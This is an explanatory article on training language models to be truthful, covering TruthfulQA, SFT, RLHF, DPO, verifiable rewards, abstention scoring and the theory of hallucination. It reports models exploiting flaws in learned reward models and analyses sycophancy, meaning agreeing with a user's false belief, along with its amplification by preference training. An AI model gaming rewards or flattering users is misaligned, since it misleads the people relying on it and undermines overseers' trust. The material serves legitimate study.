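# Fine-tuning language models for truthfulness with curated data and human feedback

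## What truthfulness means and how it is trained and measured

Fine-tuning for truthfulness means training a language model further so that it makes fewer false statements. It is needed because of how pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, works. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict the next word from the words before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the continuation people actually wrote more probable. The procedure does this whether the text is true or false. A model that has learned the task well writes as people write, producing many facts and a fair number of errors, often in the same confident tone.

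*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes two reasons why a model trained to predict text gives false answers. The first is that it has learned its training text too poorly. OpenAI's GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643) because it had not learned to generalise about multiplication. A bigger model should do better. The second is that the training text contains the false answer and so makes it likely, which the paper calls an imitative falsehood. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. People have written that sentence many times, and a model that learns the text more exactly will assign it a higher probability. The looser term hallucination covers any false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, whatever the cause.

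### Truthful, informative, honest

Lin and colleagues call an answer truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. Their standard is literal truth about the real world, so a claim that holds only within a belief system such as astrology counts as false. Abstaining (declining to answer or saying that one does not know) counts as truthful, even if the model could have given the right answer under a different prompt. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would therefore be perfectly truthful, so they also score informativeness, which is how much an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

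The answers to the mirror question show how much scores for truth and informativeness can differ. The smallest of the four GPT-3 models that Lin and colleagues tested answered "You smash a mirror", a tautology that scores the maximum of 1 for truth and 0 for informativeness. A larger model answered that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces, which is mostly true and scores 0.9 for truth. The largest gave the superstition, which answers the question directly but scores 0 for truth. "I have no comment" would have scored 1 for truth and 0.1 for informativeness.

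Honesty relates a statement to what the speaker believes, whereas truthfulness relates it to the world. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a long paper on what standards AI systems should meet when they assert things, define the terms as implications that hold for every statement $S$:

$$\text{truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$
$$\text{honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$
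$$\text{undeluded: } \text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. A model that represents the mirror superstition as a fact, and repeats it, is honest and untruthful. A model that internally represents it as a superstition, and asserts it anyway because the user seems to believe it, is neither honest nor truthful. (Fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear is sycophancy.)

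Evans and colleagues think honesty matters but chose to enforce truthfulness instead, because it is unclear what beliefs, if any, a language model has, and harder still to verify them from outside. An honesty rule also leaves a loophole. If training rewards a false statement and penalises any mismatch between statement and belief, a system can meet both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Since nobody knows the whole truth, they propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of its day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, chose truthfulness because they could compare an output with the facts but had no way to determine a black-box model's beliefs.

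### Two proposals from 2021

Both of the near-term proposals in *Truthful AI* keep the existing training machinery and change what goes into it.

Language models learn to imitate their training data, so more accurate data should make their output more accurate. Evans and colleagues suggest writing new texts and filtering old ones, with more weight on textbooks, academic papers and legal texts. They also suggest adding annotations about truth, which could come from paid annotators or from social-media users who flag false posts, and adding material that ties statements to the world, such as maps, sensor readings or database entries. A much cheaper variant keeps pretraining as it is and fine-tunes the resulting model on a small set of chosen examples. It relies on the conjecture that a large model already has an implicit grasp of what makes claims true in various fields and that a few examples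 can bring it out.

The other proposal uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text, receives a score for it and shifts towards text that scores higher. If a developer rewards clicks on headlines, the model will produce falsehoods wherever they attract clicks, perhaps without the developer noticing. Evans and colleagues propose that people set the score by carefully judging whether each statement is true, using explicit criteria such as scientific accuracy. Because the model is no longer copying anyone, it could in principle do better than its judges at some things, such as qualifying uncertain claims.

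Evans and colleagues doubted that either proposal would be enough, because both use humans as the source of ground truth. A judge may label a false statement as true out of malice or because it is hard to evaluate, and the difficulty grows as models improve. As an extreme example, they imagined a hunter-gatherer who has to judge whether birds evolved from dinosaurs. For that case they only sketched remedies, including judges assisted by other AI systems and a kind of lie detector for a model's internal states.

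The other limit is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model is trained on and those it receives in use. A model trained to be truthful on scholarly questions about politics may fail in a Twitter quarrel or on number theory, especially if the user is trying to trip it up. It could learn to abstain whenever an input looks unfamiliar, but each false alarm would then mean losing a useful answer. Evans and colleagues already had an example in UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned on many kinds of question answering that still gave false answers to the TruthfulQA questions.

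Imitating human writing has a further weakness. People write "I don't know" when they don't know the answer, so a model that imitates them learns to say it in response to questions people can't answer, which differ from the questions the model can't answer.

### How the training methods work

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method and the usual starting point for the others. People write or select a good answer $y$ to each prompt $x$ in a collection, and training continues as in pretraining, except that the model now predicts the words of the chosen answers. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to an answer, SFT minimises

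$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th word (strictly, a token, which may be a piece of a word) and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Every word of a chosen answer pulls with the same basic weight, whether or not the model had any grounds for the claim. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which sets several training methods side by side, gives the coefficient for SFT as simply 1. The method also has no negative examples, so nothing pushes directly against a wrong answer. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage and hired some 40 contractors to write demonstrations.

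Comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one, and this is the motive for learning from preferences. The raw material is preference data: pairs of answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. A reward model learns from these pairs to give any answer a numerical score $r(x,y)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

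$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A lead of one point makes the higher-scoring answer the favourite with probability 0.73, and a lead of two points with probability 0.88. Training chooses the scores that make the judges' actual choices most likely. With $y_w$ for the answer that won a comparison and $y_l$ for the one that lost, the loss is

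$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Scores learned from judges' preferences only rank answers to the same prompt against each other, so adding a constant to all of them makes no difference, and no particular score means that an answer is true. Truth affects the scores only through judges' preferences, so they can favour a convincing falsehood. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

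Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The objective to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

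The second term penalizes the model for drifting from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the language model could produce kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse into a single high-scoring reply.

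The best possible solution to this objective has a simple form, in which $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The procedure makes whichever answer the reward model scores highest more likely, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the reference model answers the mirror question with the superstition 60% of the time, with a plain true answer 20% of the time and with "I have no comment" 20% of the time, and that the reward model gives the true answer one point and the others none. With $\beta = 1$, the true answer rises to 40%, but the superstition remains more likely at 45%. With $\beta = 0.25$, the true answer reaches 93%. If the reward model had instead learned from the judges' preferences to give the point to the superstition, the same $\beta$ would have raised the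 superstition to 99%.

RLHF can also damage abilities that the reward does not measure. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on several public language tasks and recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. This kind of loss, caused by training a model for desired behaviour, is called an alignment tax.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve it for the reward:

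$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward quantity $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a score that the language model itself supplies, which measures how much more probable an answer has become than it was under the reference model:

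$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The DPO loss has the same shape as the reward model's, with this score in place of $r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. Their introduction illustrates the purpose of preference learning partly with an example about truthfulness, in which a model should know about a misconception that half the population believes but should not assert it in half of its answers.

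DPO needs no sampling from the model during training, and it can use any pairs in which one answer is truer than the other, whether a person or a program labeled them. A drawback is that the pairs usually come from the model as it was before training. *DeepSeekMath* compares sampling from the starting model with sampling from the current model on mathematics problems, using a simpler method that trains the model on its own correct answers. The two gave similar results early in training, but sampling from the current model was clearly better later.

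Where a program can check an answer, no preference data are necessary. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI describes the best-known instance in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics, a rule compares the final answer with the known solution; for programming, a compiler runs the code against test cases. The developers deliberately kept learned reward models out of this part of training, because they had seen models exploit the flaws of such reward models in long runs. For each question the model produced a group of 16 answers, and each answer's reward $r_i$ counted only relative to its group:

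$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath*. It makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative one less probable, with a cap on the size of each step and a penalty for drift as in RLHF. If 4 of 16 answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 answers score the same, the question contributes nothing to the reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that this holds however many of the answers were wrong. With this kind of reward, an abstention scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, unless the designer gives it a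 different score.

Most factual claims have no reference answers to check against, so an experimenter has to build a checker to use this method on them. The checker's accuracy then limits how good the result can be.

### TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA to measure imitative falsehoods, and it was the field's standard benchmark for years. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracies, with a median length of nine words. The researchers wrote all the questions themselves. They first drafted questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. Drawing on that experience, they wrote 380 more without testing them. Each question comes with sets of true and false reference answers and a source, often Wikipedia.

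In the main task, the model answers each question in a sentence, without having seen any examples from the test. The authors judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them. They gave each answer one of 13 labels, such as "mostly true" or "contradiction", each with a truth score fixed beforehand. An answer counts as true if it scores at least 0.5. As a cheaper substitute for human judges, they fine-tuned a smaller GPT-3 to predict these labels as true or false, and it agreed with the human judgments 90 to 96% of the time on held-out models from the main families. It was less accurate on long and carefully qualified answers, which it tended to mark as false, so it can underrate models trained to qualify their claims.

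The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, and the human participant on 94%. The human figure comes from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access, so it measures what a reasonably careful reader can look up rather than what people know. The 58% is for the largest GPT-3 with a "helpful" prompt, which describes a professor who researches each question, avoids common myths and replies "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The default prompt contained only a few trivia questions with answers. The comparison shows that a prompt encouraging caution and declining to answer can raise the truthfulness score without any training.

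| Model and prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3 175B, "helpful" | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-3 175B, no prompt | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3 175B, as a blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| UnifiedQA, smallest | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% |

The share of true answers rose by 37.7 points under the helpful prompt, or about 308 of the 817 questions, but the share of answers both true and informative rose by only 3.2 points, or about 26 questions. By subtraction, informative but false answers fell from 79.4% to 41.9%, while true but uninformative answers rose from 2.2% to 36.7%. On balance, roughly nine tenths of the falsehoods that disappeared were replaced by non-answers. This is still an improvement for a reader who would have believed the falsehoods, but it is much smaller than the 37.7-point rise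 if the aim was a model that tells people more true things. By that measure, the helpful prompt did slightly worse than no prompt at all. Similarly, the smallest UnifiedQA model, with 60 million parameters, tied with the best model on truth but gave a true and informative answer to only one question in twelve.

Larger models generally did worse, which was the result that drew most attention. True answers fell from 37.0% for the smallest GPT-3 to 20.4% for the largest, and the largest model in the open GPT-Neo/J family was 17 points less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Lin and colleagues took this as a sign of imitation, and they tested whether odd wording was causing the errors instead. Larger models did better when they changed one to three words to turn a question into ordinary trivia, and paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores.

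The explanation is plausible, but the decline is partly due to small models more often saying too little to be wrong. Over the same range of GPT-3 sizes, informative answers rose from 72.7% to 97.6%, and answers that were both true and informative rose from 14.2% to 18.2%, with a slightly higher value at an intermediate size. In a later version of the paper, Lin and colleagues report that newer models, with fine-tuning or more heavily filtered training data, improved again at the largest sizes, though slowly.

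Small differences between TruthfulQA scores mean little. TruthfulQA estimates from two outside checks that readers would dispute its verdict on 2 to 6% of questions, and 43 questions were reworded to remove ambiguities. It also warns that a high score does not show that a model is truthful in a specialised field, in long texts or in an extended conversation. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so a recent model may have seen them in training, and its high score may reflect memory rather than truthfulness.

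The multiple-choice form of the test has drawn the most criticism. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each reference answer, without asking it to write one, and reports the share that falls on the true answers. Lin and colleagues regarded this as secondary to written answers, but other groups adopted it widely because it is cheap to run and needs no judges. In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules about the answer options could pick the right one almost 80% of the time with the question hidden. Lin and colleagues responded the same month with a revised version that offers one true and one false answer per question, and recommended it over the old ones. They found that models scored much the same on both, which suggests that the models had not been exploiting the flaw and that older results are probably sound in this respect. TruthfulQA remains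 useful for interpreting experiments from 2021 to 2024, but it is weak evidence about a current model.

### Measuring long answers and abstentions

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims. FActScore, a measure from 2023, splits a text into short single claims, checks each against a reference source and reports factual precision, the share of checkable claims that are true. The original test used biographies written by models, with Wikipedia as the reference. If Wikipedia supports 16 of a biography's 20 claims, the biography scores 80%. The measure does not account for what a text leaves out, so a model can raise its score by omitting low-confidence details. Experimenters therefore usually need to report the number of claims as well.

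SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, consists of several thousand short factual questions, each with a single undisputed answer. A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If two models each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, but the first gets 60 wrong while the second gets 10 wrong and abstains on 50, their plain accuracy is the same. The first is right on 40% of the questions it attempts and the second on 80%, while TruthfulQA's truth score would give the second 90%. The three categories don't show how many of the 50 abstentions were over-refusals, meaning questions the model could have answered correctly. To find out, a tester has to press the model for an answer anyway, or ask how confident it is and check its calibration, meaning whether answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

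## Theory: which training signals favour true answers

Every training method described above makes some answers more probable at the expense of others. One can often calculate which answers those will be before training a model. Three such calculations have shaped the work on truthfulness, and they concern copying a writer's answers, grading answers as right or wrong, and learning from people's preferences.

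### Copying someone who knows more, or less

Suppose the writers of example answers have looked up the birthdays of little-known people, and the model has no information about the dates. Because the writers always give a date, the model's best policy under SFT on new birthday questions is to spread its probability evenly over 365 dates and assign none to "I don't know". It will then name a date every time, in the writers' confident tone, and be wrong 364 times in 365.

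Leo Gao gave the general form of the argument in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research. (Behaviour cloning is the reinforcement learning term for training on demonstrations.) If $h$ stands for whatever the writer knows and the model does not, the model's best prediction of the writer's text $x$ is

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

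Sampling from this mixture means drawing a value of $h$ from the model's own guesses and then writing like someone who had observed it. Gao's main worry was that if the developers forget to give the model one fact that the writer had, the model will make it up and nothing in the output will show this.

Under the same formula, a writer who knows less than the model and puts "I don't know" where it could have answered teaches it to withhold what it knows. Gao thought this less dangerous, though it could lead people to underestimate a model. One model can make both kinds of error if the writer knows more than it does in one field and less in another. Differences in skill can cause the same problem. If a demonstrator is good at mental arithmetic and seldom uses a calculator, a model that is bad at mental arithmetic will learn to use the calculator just as seldom. A comment on *Behavior Cloning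 is Miscalibrated* cites a related paper from the same year, by Pedro Ortega and colleagues, on what they call delusions in sequence models.

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman brought the argument to a much wider audience in his talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). He argued that supervised learning is not enough to avoid hallucination and that RLHF can improve both a model's truthfulness and its ability to express uncertainty. Researchers needed such an argument; Goldberg (2023), for example, wrote in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that he had been puzzled for a while about why reinforcement learning should be better than learning from demonstrations.

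The argument depends on the assumptions that people write the examples without regard to what the model knows, and that the model learns a general habit of answering along with the particular facts. A developer can make the first assumption false by questioning the model beforehand and using "I don't know" as the example answer wherever it fails. If the model can recognise such questions, imitation will then teach it to abstain when it should. The argument therefore applies to careless example answers, not to SFT as such, and experiments with curated examples have tested both sides of this claim. However, examples chosen this way are specific to one model, whose knowledge may change as it trains. Gao considered putting everything the writer knows into the model's input instead, but thought this impractical because so much of what people know goes unstated.

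He saw more promise in reinforcement learning, because an agent that is consistently over- or underconfident collects less reward. His reservations were that models can exploit flaws in a reward, and that the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model applies to changes that improve calibration as much as to any others. The main claim also holds only if the reward in use penalises overconfidence, which the most common way of grading language models does not do.

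### Why pretrained models make errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat pretraining and later training separately. For pretraining, they assume the favourable case in which the training text contains no errors. A model fitted to such text will still produce errors, because generating only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising which statements are valid.

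To make this exact, they turn the language model into a classifier. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid strings, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible but erroneous ones, and $\hat p(x)$ the probability the model gives to a string $x$. The classifier accepts $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Half of its test consists of strings from the training distribution and half of errors drawn evenly from $\mathcal{E}$. If $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate on this test, the share of errors in the model's own output satisfies

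$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the probability the model assigns to accepted strings and their share of the training distribution.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Any error that the classifier accepts has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the model generates accepted errors at least as often as a uniform draw from all errors would. The classifier may also reject valid strings. Calibration implies that it rejects about the same share of the model's output as of the training distribution. Each rejected string has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so valid ones make up at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the output, and the rest of the rejected output must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because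 each half of the test has a weight of one half in the classifier's error rate.

The model that gives each of 365 birthdays a probability of 1/365 is a good check on the bound. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and every date falls below it. The classifier therefore rejects every date and is wrong on half of the test. Leaving "I don't know" aside, the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is also 99.7%.

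Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If it were large, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted strings by a constant would lower the training loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already linked calibration to error for facts that follow no pattern in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The newer paper recovers their result and extends it to prompts and abstentions. For such facts, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. The guarantee needs a lot of data, because one of its correction terms lowers the guaranteed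 error rate by 12 percentage points with a million training examples and by 1.5 points with a hundred million.

Some errors have causes other than a lack of pattern in the facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 across ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found one. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's errors to a poor model for the task. Models can also repeat falsehoods from their training text (imitative falsehoods), but Kalai and colleagues exclude this source of error by assuming that the text is error-free.

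A finished system can still avoid hallucinating. A program that answered questions from a database of questions and answers, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would also be a very badly calibrated model of human text, as the bound requires. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the company's summary of the paper, also argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

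### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Whether models learn to abstain depends on later training, and Kalai and colleagues think that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is right with probability $p$ scores $p$ points on average for answering and 0 for abstaining, so answering is the better choice even at $p = 0.01$. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but an abstention may still score lower under its guidelines than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

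Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. Answering then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0.$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. A model that is 60% sure of its answer faces these choices:

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
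|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | abstain |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds. The rule also gives different scores to the two models in the SimpleQA example above, which each had 40 right answers. At $t = 0.5$, the model with 60 wrong answers scores −20 and the one with 10 scores 30.

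Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that several school and university entrance exams have used. Kalai and colleagues add two conditions. First, the test must state the confidence threshold, because otherwise a cautious model will win under some penalties and a bold one under others, and nobody can say which is better. Second, the penalty must be part of the benchmarks that developers already compete on. If a separate hallucination test rewards abstention while nine well-known benchmarks punish it, a developer who wants a good overall record will still train a model that guesses.

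### Rewards for stated confidence

A threshold shows only whether a model's confidence lies above or below $t$. To obtain the number itself, a developer can ask the model to state a confidence $q$ with each answer and score it with a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting its real probability. The best-known is the Brier score, a penalty of $(q-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

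$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The reported confidence $q$ affects only the $(q-p)^2$ term of the average penalty, and that term is zero when $q = p$. At a real confidence of 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6, 0.33 for reporting 0.9 and 0.40 for claiming certainty. Without the squaring, the penalty would be $|q-o|$, which averages 0.48 for an accurate report of 0.6 but only 0.40 for a claim of certainty, so training on it would produce overconfidence.

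If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer to which it assigns zero probability and stating a confidence of 0. The reward must therefore also include a term for correctness, for example $o - (q-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If the model accurately reports the probability $p$ that its answer is correct, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so the model does best by giving the answer it considers most probable and reporting that probability.

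This combined reward turns out to be the threshold rule in another form. Multiply the threshold scores by $1-t$, so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$, and draw $t$ evenly between 0 and 1. A model that answers whenever $q$ exceeds $t$ then receives, on average over the thresholds,

$$\int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = \tfrac12\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] \ \text{if right}, \qquad -\int_0^q t\,dt = -\tfrac12 q^2 \ \text{if wrong}.$$

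Both are exactly half of $o - (q-o)^2$. A developer can thus reward many decisions to answer or abstain, or one stated number, and create the same incentive. (Experimenters have trained models on rewards of both types.)

The pretraining loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual text, is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards accurate probabilities about what a person will write next. This only seems to conflict with Gao's claim that imitation gives no incentive for calibration, which concerns the confidence expressed in the answer. A model that gives each of 365 dates the same probability is perfectly calibrated in the first sense, and anyone who inspects the probabilities can see that it is uncertain, but a user sees only one date, stated without any sign of doubt.

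### Does a model have any confidence to report?

The threshold rule helps only if something inside the model tracks its chance of being right and can influence what it writes. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) deny this in *Incentives or Ontology?*, a direct rebuttal of Kalai and colleagues. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, continues patterns of words and has no representation of what it knows. On their account, a low probability shows that a phrase is rare in such a context, not that the model recognises its ignorance. The network must always produce some continuation, so it never chooses between answering and withholding, and "I don't know" is just another learned phrase. They conclude that only an outside component can prevent hallucination. Theirs, a "Licensing Oracle", checks claims against a structured store of facts and forces the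 model to abstain when the check fails. They report that it let no false answers through.

Kalai and colleagues also hold that pretraining produces errors, and that it does so in any model fitted to text, not just transformers. The rest of the argument goes too far. "I don't know" is a continuation like any other, so training can make it more likely in the contexts where a model would be wrong, provided these differ detectably from the contexts where it would be right. There is evidence that they do. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The success of an outside checker shows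 that checking works where a store of facts exists, but it leaves open how much a change of reward could achieve without one.

Other replies dispute how much of the hallucination problem is due to grading. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that right-or-wrong scores reward guessing, but treats this as amplifying a baseline error rate that has other causes, including flawed data. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable ground truth on all inputs. Much of the conflict between this result and OpenAI's claim that hallucinations are avoidable is over definitions. If any mismatch with the true answer counts as a hallucination, then so does abstaining whenever an answer exists, and nobody claims that a model can answer everything. Calibration may also matter less to the theory than Kalai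 and Vempala's first result suggested, since *Innovation* (2026) notes that Wu and colleagues derived the inevitability of hallucination without assuming calibration.

### How preference training enlarges a bias

Right-or-wrong grading at least requires a known right answer, whereas truth affects a reward model's scores only through raters' choices. Suppose, for illustration, that raters give an answer 1 point for being true and 1.5 points for agreeing with the user. A false answer that agrees then scores 1.5, and a true one that disagrees scores 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters prefer the false answer with probability $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%, even though they value truth.

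Optimization does not preserve that ratio. By the formula for the best policy given earlier, training multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards and $\beta$ the strength of the drift penalty. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the half-point difference has these effects:

| Drift penalty $\beta$ | Odds for the false, agreeable answer | Its probability |
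|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

At $\beta = 1$ the model gives the agreeable falsehood as often as the raters prefer it. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are $e^5$, so the model gives it almost every time, even though only a modest majority of raters prefer it. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the reference model agreed with the user 1% of the time, the tuned model would do so about 60% of the time at this setting. If the reference model agreed only once in 10,000 answers, the tuned model's rate would stay below 2%.

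Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general version. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. In the notation used here (their $\beta$ is the inverse of this one), training changes the rate of endorsement by

$$\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(A(y),\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big).$$

Sycophancy therefore rises when answers that agree with the user are overrepresented among high-reward answers. Under weak optimization, this happens when agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimization, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing answers with extreme scores can increase sycophancy even if correcting answers have the higher mean.

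If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the rater bias that creates the difference in mean reward is the average log-odds with which an endorsing answer beats a correcting one. Endorsing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower mean reward. Suppose ten endorsing answers are each compared with the same correction. Nine are mild, and raters prefer each of them 60% of the time, but the tenth is so blatant that they prefer it only 1% of the time. The endorsing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so the mean reward favours the correction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which deals with biases that come from the rater's own state, relies on the same mechanism, in which a reward model learns a bias and optimization amplifies it.

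Whether training favours the true answer depends on the sign of the difference in reward. If the invented weights are swapped, so that truth earns 1.5 points and agreement 1, the same arithmetic makes the true answer 148 times as likely as the false one. Only data can show which case is more common. Studies of human raters have measured these preferences directly, and Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models. They used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one, and scored 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each. The mean reward favoured endorsement on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts and correction on the rest. They also drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the theory predicts, sycophancy grew with the number of answers drawn on prompts where the mean reward favoured endorsement, and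 fell on the others.

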